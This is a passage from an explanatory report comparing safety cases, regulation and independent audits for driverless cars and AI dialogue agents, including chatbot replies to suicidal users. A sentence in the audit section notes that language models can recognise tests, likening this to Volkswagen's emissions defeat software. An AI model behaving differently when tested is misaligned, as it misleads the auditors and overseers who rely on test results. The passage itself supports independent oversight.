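Suppose a developer wants to show that its dialogue agent responds acceptably to users at risk of suicide. The top claim must be quantitative, for example that fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations with these users contain a dangerous reply. The claim's context might be a particular version of the product, including its system prompt and filters, used by English-speaking adults.

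The claim would depend on five smaller ones, all of which must hold:

| Claim | Evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Clinicians can define a dangerous reply | Written guidelines and separate ratings of the same replies | The clinicians who judged replies for OpenAI agreed only 71% to 77% of the time |
| 2. The grader applies that definition correctly | Comparison with clinicians' ratings | It may make different errors on new conversations |
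| 3. The product stays below the limit in tests | 3,000 conversations without a dangerous reply | A grader that misses 20% of failures raises the requirement to 3,750 |
| **4. The test conversations resemble real ones (weakest step)** | Simulated users and real chat histories | Real conversations can last for months |
| 5. Updates don't undo the result | The same tests before every update | The company may skip them for changes that look minor |

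OpenAI's published results wouldn't support the third claim, since its updated GPT-5 still gave unacceptable answers in 9% of difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm. Some of those answers may not have been dangerous, but the results still fall well short of the claim.

The fourth claim has the weakest evidence, because test conversations are usually far shorter than those in reported cases of harm. Suppose 5% of at-risk conversations are very long, and 4% of those contain a dangerous reply. Even if the agent never fails in a shorter conversation, the overall rate is then 1 in 500, which is twice the limit, and another 100,000 short tests wouldn't reveal it.

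Testing on real chat histories would help, but the new model would be continuing conversations in which another model wrote the earlier replies. A developer could instead release the product gradually and have clinicians check a random sample of long conversations. It could also limit the safety claim to shorter conversations and have the product pass longer ones to a separate safeguard, which would need its own tests.

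The limit of 1 in 1,000 is also debatable. If 1.8 million ChatGPT users show signs of suicidal planning or intent each week and each has one relevant conversation, this limit would allow up to 1,800 conversations with a dangerous reply every week.

### How safe is safe enough?

One standard for releasing driverless cars is a positive risk balance, which means that the cars must cause less harm overall than the human driving they replace. A German government ethics commission adopted this principle in 2017. Regulators can measure whether cars meet it, at least for common types of crash. Waymo's record on surface streets meets the standard comfortably for serious injuries.

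Waymo and the main automotive safety standards use a different criterion, the absence of unreasonable risk. Under it, a good average safety record doesn't excuse a dangerous fault that the company could reasonably have corrected, so repeatedly passing stopped school buses could be unacceptable even in a fleet with very few crashes.

The word "unreasonable" is hard to apply because, as Salem, Kirschbaum and colleagues (2024) point out in *Risk Management Core*, nobody has defined a reasonable level of risk for systems at Level 3 and above. With ordinary driver assistance, a human can override the system, so engineers can use the human driver's abilities as a reference. A driverless car has no human driver to fall back on, and EU rules leave the manufacturer to define its own acceptance criteria.

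Both criteria can also hide unfairness between groups. Suppose a city has 100 road deaths a year, 80 of them in vehicles and 20 among pedestrians and cyclists. Driverless cars then cut deaths in vehicles to 50 but raise deaths among pedestrians and cyclists to 30. Total deaths fall by 20%, but people outside the cars face 50% more risk, and many of them never chose to use a robotaxi. Waymo's separate criterion for vulnerable road users should catch this, and Waymo has recorded far fewer pedestrian injuries than expected from the human benchmark. A dialogue agent could have the same problem if it became safer in English but more dangerous in other languages.

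### Does waiting cost lives?

Kalra and Groves argued in *The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 RAND report, that waiting for nearly perfect driverless cars would lead to more deaths. They compared releasing the cars when they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. They repeated the comparison for many possible futures, varying their assumptions about how quickly the cars would spread and improve. In the long run, early release saved more lives in every case they explored, often hundreds of thousands more.

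The immediate benefit of early release would be modest. If human drivers kill 40,000 people a year, and driverless cars that are 10% safer take over a tenth of the driving, they would save about 400 lives a year. Most of the benefit would come later, because early release lets the cars spread and improve sooner.

Koopman objects that a company can't know its cars are 10% safer before it releases them. Kalra's own earlier paper with Paddock, *Driving to Safety*, supports him. By its method, a fleet would have to drive about 50 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating a 10% reduction in deaths. If the cars turned out to be 10% more dangerous, releasing them would cause 400 more deaths a year. Koopman adds that a better average safety record doesn't justify negligent driving or shifting risk onto pedestrians. A bad crash can also set the technology back, as happened at Uber and Cruise.

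Waymo's history supports part of each argument. If the company had waited for statistical proof about deaths, human drivers covering its 271.3 million miles would probably have had about 54 more serious crashes. But Waymo tested its cars for years with trained drivers and then expanded city by city. It didn't release them widely in the hope that they were 10% safer, and its gradual approach is easier to defend than a low safety threshold. Dialogue agents reached hundreds of millions of people without a comparable estimate of how many deaths they might prevent or cause.

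## Regulators and independent checks

Governments can require a company to prove its product is safe before release, or let the company release it and intervene if something goes wrong. For cars, the European Union relies mainly on approval before release, while US federal law relies mainly on correcting problems afterwards. California combines the two approaches. Dialogue agents need little prior approval anywhere, and many of the newer rules for them cover catastrophes rather than ordinary conversations.

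### Self-certification in the United States

US carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and NHTSA doesn't approve them before sale. Those standards cover equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags, but not how well an ADS drives. A company can therefore put driverless software in an ordinary car without any federal official examining the software first. If NHTSA later finds a safety defect, it can order a recall.

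Cars without a steering wheel or pedals need exemptions from NHTSA, because some of its standards assume that a human is driving. In July 2026, NHTSA exempted the robotaxi company Zoox from parts of eight standards, according to Hunton's *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework* (2026). Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026) reports that Zoox may deploy up to 2,500 cars a year for two years. NHTSA also kept the power to issue "Operational Authorizations", which it can widen as the software matures, an arrangement close to prior approval.

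Tesla launched its Cybercab without going through that process, and NHTSA opened an investigation. Ann Carlson, a former acting head of the agency, called the investigation a likely sign that NHTSA is "super frustrated with Tesla" (Bode, 2026, *Musk’s Robotaxis Under Investigation For Dodging Safety Standards*).

NHTSA may soon have less of this leverage. Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that in June the agency proposed dropping the brake pedal requirement for cars without manual controls. Land Line's *DOT clearing path for driverless vehicles* reports that a similar proposal for turn signals and other lighting controls was open for comment until 26 November. These changes make sense, since a car without a driver doesn't need a brake pedal. But fewer companies would then need an exemption, and NHTSA can attach conditions only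 to companies that ask for one.

A federal driving test would fill that gap, but it is probably years away. NHTSA plans to ask the public how to assess an ADS's driving, according to the regulatory agenda on the Office of Management and Budget's site, and expects eventually to require tests that are "objective, practicable, and repeatable". A three-year, $5 million research consortium will gather data for such standards. NHTSA has withdrawn AV STEP, a proposed voluntary programme that would have included independent assessments of companies' safety processes.

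### What companies must report after a crash

NHTSA's main source of information is a standing order that it first issued in 2021 and last amended in 2025. Under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), a company must report a crash within five days of learning of it if the ADS was on at any point in the 30 seconds before impact and any of these things happened:

- somebody died or went to hospital for treatment
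- a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user
- an airbag deployed
- a vehicle needed towing.

Companies report less serious crashes monthly, generally if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000 or the driverless car hit something. The order also covers crashes in which the car made no contact but allegedly contributed, for example by braking suddenly. Late or false reports can cost a company $27,874 per violation per day, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations.

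Before the amendment, companies had one day, rather than five, to report the most serious crashes. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* justifies the change by noting that the agency's own follow-up often took several days. The new deadline is a reasonable compromise and still short.

The order has more important gaps. Companies only have to report crashes, so they don't have to report a car that drives past a school bus without hitting anything. They also don't have to report miles driven. NHTSA publishes most of each report, but companies may ask it to withhold the written description and whether the car was inside its ODD, two of the most useful details for an outside investigator. The order expires in April 2028 unless NHTSA renews it.

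### Bills in Congress

The SELF DRIVE Act would set national rules for driverless cars and override state ones (Briceno, 2026, *Congress moves to set national rules for self-driving cars, overriding states*). A House subcommittee passed it 12 to 11 in February 2026. Smart Cities Dive reports that Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, objected that the draft didn't require companies to routinely submit their safety cases to regulators. A safety case would add little to what companies already do if no regulator read it.

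The wider Motor Vehicle Modernization Act did better in committee, with a vote of 48 to 1, according to the legislative tracker Congress Docket. Consumer Reports (2026) expected it to become part of a larger transport bill. In July, the transport secretary asked Congress to require safety management systems, alongside a pilot programme that would override state laws. In late November, Land Line's *Autonomous trucks are hitting the road. Are the laws ready?* reported that there were still no clear nationwide safety rules.

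### California's permits and targeted restrictions

California requires a company to get permits in stages: testing with a safety driver, then testing without one, then commercial service. Under rules adopted on 28 April 2026, a company must complete 50,000 miles of testing in each phase for cars, or 500,000 for heavy trucks. It must also prepare a safety case, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

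The mileage requirement sets a minimum amount of practice but does not prove safety. By the 3/*n* rule, 50,000 miles without an injury crash would still be consistent with a rate as high as 60 injury crashes per million miles, about 16 times Waymo's human benchmark. Nearly all of the argument for safety therefore has to come from the safety case.

The bigger change gives the DMV more ways to respond to a failure. Previously, it could only suspend or revoke a permit, and it had acted against just two companies, Pony.ai and Cruise, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). When Cruise's cars blocked emergency crews in August 2023, the DMV had to get Cruise to agree to halve its fleet. It can now limit a company's fleet size, roads, operating hours or weather conditions, or require a person in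 the vehicle. In November the DMV used this power to ban Waymo from freeways without ending its service on city streets. To have a restriction lifted, a company must submit data showing that it has corrected the problem.

California has also changed the data it collects. Companies no longer report disengagements, the occasions when a test driver takes over or the automation switches off. Instead, they report miles driven, system failures, "immobilizations" and, during testing, hard braking. If the DMV publishes the mileage, outsiders could finally calculate crash rates for Waymo's competitors in the state.

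However, the definition of an immobilization is narrow, covering only a car that is stuck in a traffic lane until somebody retrieves it or drives it away. Most of Waymo's long stops during the San Francisco power outage would not have counted, because people had to retrieve only a few of the cars by hand.

Other new rules respond to such events. Companies must answer emergency crews within 30 seconds and direct their cars to leave an emergency zone within two minutes of an official's order. NHTSA warned developers in July of "a clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with emergency crews, so the problem extends beyond one outage.

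The rules for traffic violations are weaker. Since 1 July 2026, police have been able to issue a company a notice of noncompliance, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). The company has 72 hours to pass it to the DMV, or 24 if the officer marks it as urgent. But the notice carries no set penalty, and the police don't have to send the DMV a copy, so the state relies on the company to report its own violation.

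### Europe, Britain and China

In the EU, a manufacturer can't sell a driverless car until a national authority approves the type. Regulation 2022/1426 sets the rules for Level 4 vehicles. The manufacturer must document its hazard analysis and tests. The authority examines this documentation, audits the company's safety management and has vehicles tested. After approval, the manufacturer must report dangerous events in service, and the authority can then demand a correction or withdraw the approval.

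*A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (Nolte, Brettin et al., 2025) compares this regulation with UN Regulation 157, which covers Level 3 systems. Both define an unreasonable risk as one greater than that of a "competently and carefully driven" manual vehicle. This threshold is stricter than Waymo's benchmark of the average driver, but harder to check. UN negotiators have also drawn up a broader regulation for automated driving systems, based on a safety case, an audit of the company, tests and monitoring in service.

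Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle must be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver before the government will authorise it as self-driving. A named company then takes legal responsibility for how the vehicle drives, and commits a crime if it withholds important safety information. The regulator can fine the company or suspend the authorisation, and separate inspectors investigate incidents to learn from them instead of assigning blame. The government planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027, with smaller pilot services before then.

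Robotaxi companies in China typically need permits from each city, first to test with a safety driver and later to run driverless service on approved roads. A city can therefore stop one company locally, but companies must satisfy many authorities. Outsiders also see much less crash data than in the US.

### Rules for dialogue agents

The main rules for dialogue agents differ in whether they cover everyday harm or only disasters.

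| Rule | What the company must do | Everyday conversational harm? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Evaluate the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents | Partly |
| California SB 243 | Publish and follow a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts | Yes, but no test before release |
| California SB 53 | Publish a plan for catastrophic risks and report critical incidents | No |
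| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish a safety plan and report incidents within 72 hours | No |
| China's rules on human-like services, from July 2026 | Detect and respond to distress and dependence | Yes |

The AI Act requires developers of the largest models to search for failures through adversarial testing. Its voluntary code of practice focuses most of this testing on weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and large-scale manipulation. However, the Act's definition of a serious incident includes a death or serious harm to health, so a developer could have to report a suicide linked to its chatbot even if it never had to test for that risk. The European Commission can also require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model.

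SB 243 comes closest to addressing the harms alleged in the lawsuits against Character.AI and OpenAI. It applies to chatbots that can meet a user's social needs, which may well include ChatGPT. From July 2027, companies must report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. Like OpenAI's count of the referrals ChatGPT gave Adam Raine, this number means little by itself. Users can sue over violations, which gives companies a reason to comply, but the law sets no maximum failure rate.

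SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people in a single incident, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A model that gave dangerous replies to thousands of suicidal users, one at a time, would probably fall outside that definition. Illinois and California have also passed laws on outside audits of AI. How much these laws help ordinary users will depend on what the auditors must examine, since checking a company's plan for bioweapons risks doesn't show how its chatbot responds to a delusional user.

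China's regulator took a more direct approach in December 2025, when it published draft rules that would require companies to have a human take over when a user threatens suicide, remind users to take a break after two hours, and submit a safety assessment once a service reaches a million registered users. Human takeover would be expensive because crisis detectors produce many false alarms, but the assessment is close to the prior check that Western chatbots lack.

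In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children before and after release. Their answers could reveal whether anyone looked for these failures, but such an inquiry doesn't set a standard that products must meet.

Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which would require developers of the largest models to report incidents and submit to independent verification. The bill, which is also aimed at severe risks, was still waiting for a committee hearing in mid-September. A related proposal would block for three years state laws on how companies build models but leave in place state rules on how people use AI, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

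| | Driverless cars | Dialogue agents |
|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | California, the EU, Britain and Chinese cities require it; US federal law usually doesn't | Rare; China's draft rules included safety assessments |
| Incident reporting | Within five days for serious US crashes | Mainly for catastrophic risks in the US; broader in the EU |
| Power to stop service | Recalls, permit suspensions and targeted restrictions | The EU can withdraw a model; US authorities rely largely on lawsuits |
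| Independent audit | Part of approval in the EU | Some US state laws; outside evaluators under the EU code |
| Public data | Individual US crash reports, but not every company's mileage | System cards and company estimates, with no failure rate for ordinary use |

Regulators can sometimes stop a chatbot under other laws. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks in 2023, until OpenAI changed its privacy information and added an age check. The block was quick and effective, but it addressed privacy rather than dangerous replies.

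### Do outside checks work?

Recalls have a mixed record. After a Pony.ai test car hit a road divider in October 2021, investigators traced the crash to small rounding errors that had made the software shut down. The company corrected the code, and NHTSA accepted the remedy for all three affected cars. Engineers can easily confirm that a fault like this is fixed, because they can find the line of code that caused it.

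Waymo's construction-zone fault was much harder to identify, and CBS News reports that it recurred after the June recall. A recall requires the company to describe the defect publicly, but not to have the new software independently tested before the cars return to the road. Waymo's filings are the best available accounts of what went wrong.

Mandatory reporting also depends on companies being honest. Cruise did not disclose in its early crash reports to NHTSA that its car had dragged a pedestrian, and in 2024 it agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty. Even honest reports can be misleading. NHTSA says that companies have sometimes confused driverless systems with Level 2 driver assistance.

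The best experimental evidence on third-party audits comes from a randomised trial of factories in Gujarat, India, which Esther Duflo and colleagues published in 2013. Factories there normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who often recorded illegal emissions as legal. In the treatment group, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and checked some of their readings. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to record illegal emissions as legal, and the factories then polluted less. Pollution is easier to measure than safe driving or a good reply, but auditors of self-driving cars and dialogue agents would probably also report more accurately if the companies they audit didn't pay them.

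Carmakers have also cheated on official tests. Volkswagen fitted about 11 million diesel cars with software that recognised laboratory emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. The deception was discovered after researchers at West Virginia University measured emissions on real roads. Language models can also recognise tests, even if nobody has programmed them to cheat. Auditors should therefore sample real use as well as run the company's tests.

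Prior approval can also fail, because a regulator that relies on the manufacturer's analysis can repeat the manufacturer's mistakes. The US aviation regulator, the FAA, approved the Boeing 737 MAX after leaving much of the detailed checking to Boeing's employees. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a flight-control system repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty sensor reading.

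Aviation's reporting of near misses is a better example. Since 1976, pilots and controllers have been able to send confidential reports to a system run by NASA rather than the regulator. NASA removes their names, and a pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. People therefore report dangerous events that nobody else would have noticed. The risk of dying on a US commercial flight fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008, according to the joint government and industry safety team, although better aircraft and training also contributed.

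A similar system would suit driverless cars, which record their own near misses. Companies could share reports of school bus violations or close calls in construction zones, so that competitors could test for the same fault. It would suit dialogue agents less well, because the company often doesn't know that a conversation went badly. A promise of leniency also makes more sense for a pilot who makes an honest mistake than for a company that repeats the same failure.

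### Cost, delay and skill

Reporting crashes takes little work. NHTSA estimates that its order takes all companies together 19,208 hours a year, or about ten full-time jobs, down from 31,319 hours before the amendment. Checking conversations needn't take much work either. At five minutes per reply, a clinician could check the 3,000 replies needed to support a limit of 1 in 1,000 in 250 hours. Building a fair sample and protecting users' privacy would cost more, but a company with a billion users should be able to afford it.

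Delay is a more serious objection, since waiting for a safer car can itself lead to deaths. Nolte and colleagues note that Europe has to write its rules before a technology can enter the market, which can put it at a disadvantage to the US. But California's mileage rule by itself adds little delay, since a hundred cars that each drive 100 miles a day would cover the required 50,000 test miles in five days.

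Software updates make the problem harder because an authority that had to approve every release could delay an urgent repair. A sensible compromise would let companies install safety fixes immediately and report them, but require approval before they expand to freeways or a new city, or return to a place where a fix has already failed. For dialogue agents, developers could run a fixed set of outside tests before each update, which should take hours or days instead of months.

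The third common objection is that regulators and auditors don't understand the technology. Nolte and colleagues agree that authorities need enough expertise to avoid writing rules that no engineer could meet. Officials who know less than the company may also rely too heavily on it, as happened with the 737 MAX. Paying for specialists would help, but auditors can also do useful work without understanding a neural network's parameters. They can check that a company ran the tests it claims to have run, choose a random sample of logs themselves, and have clinicians or experienced drivers judge what the system did.
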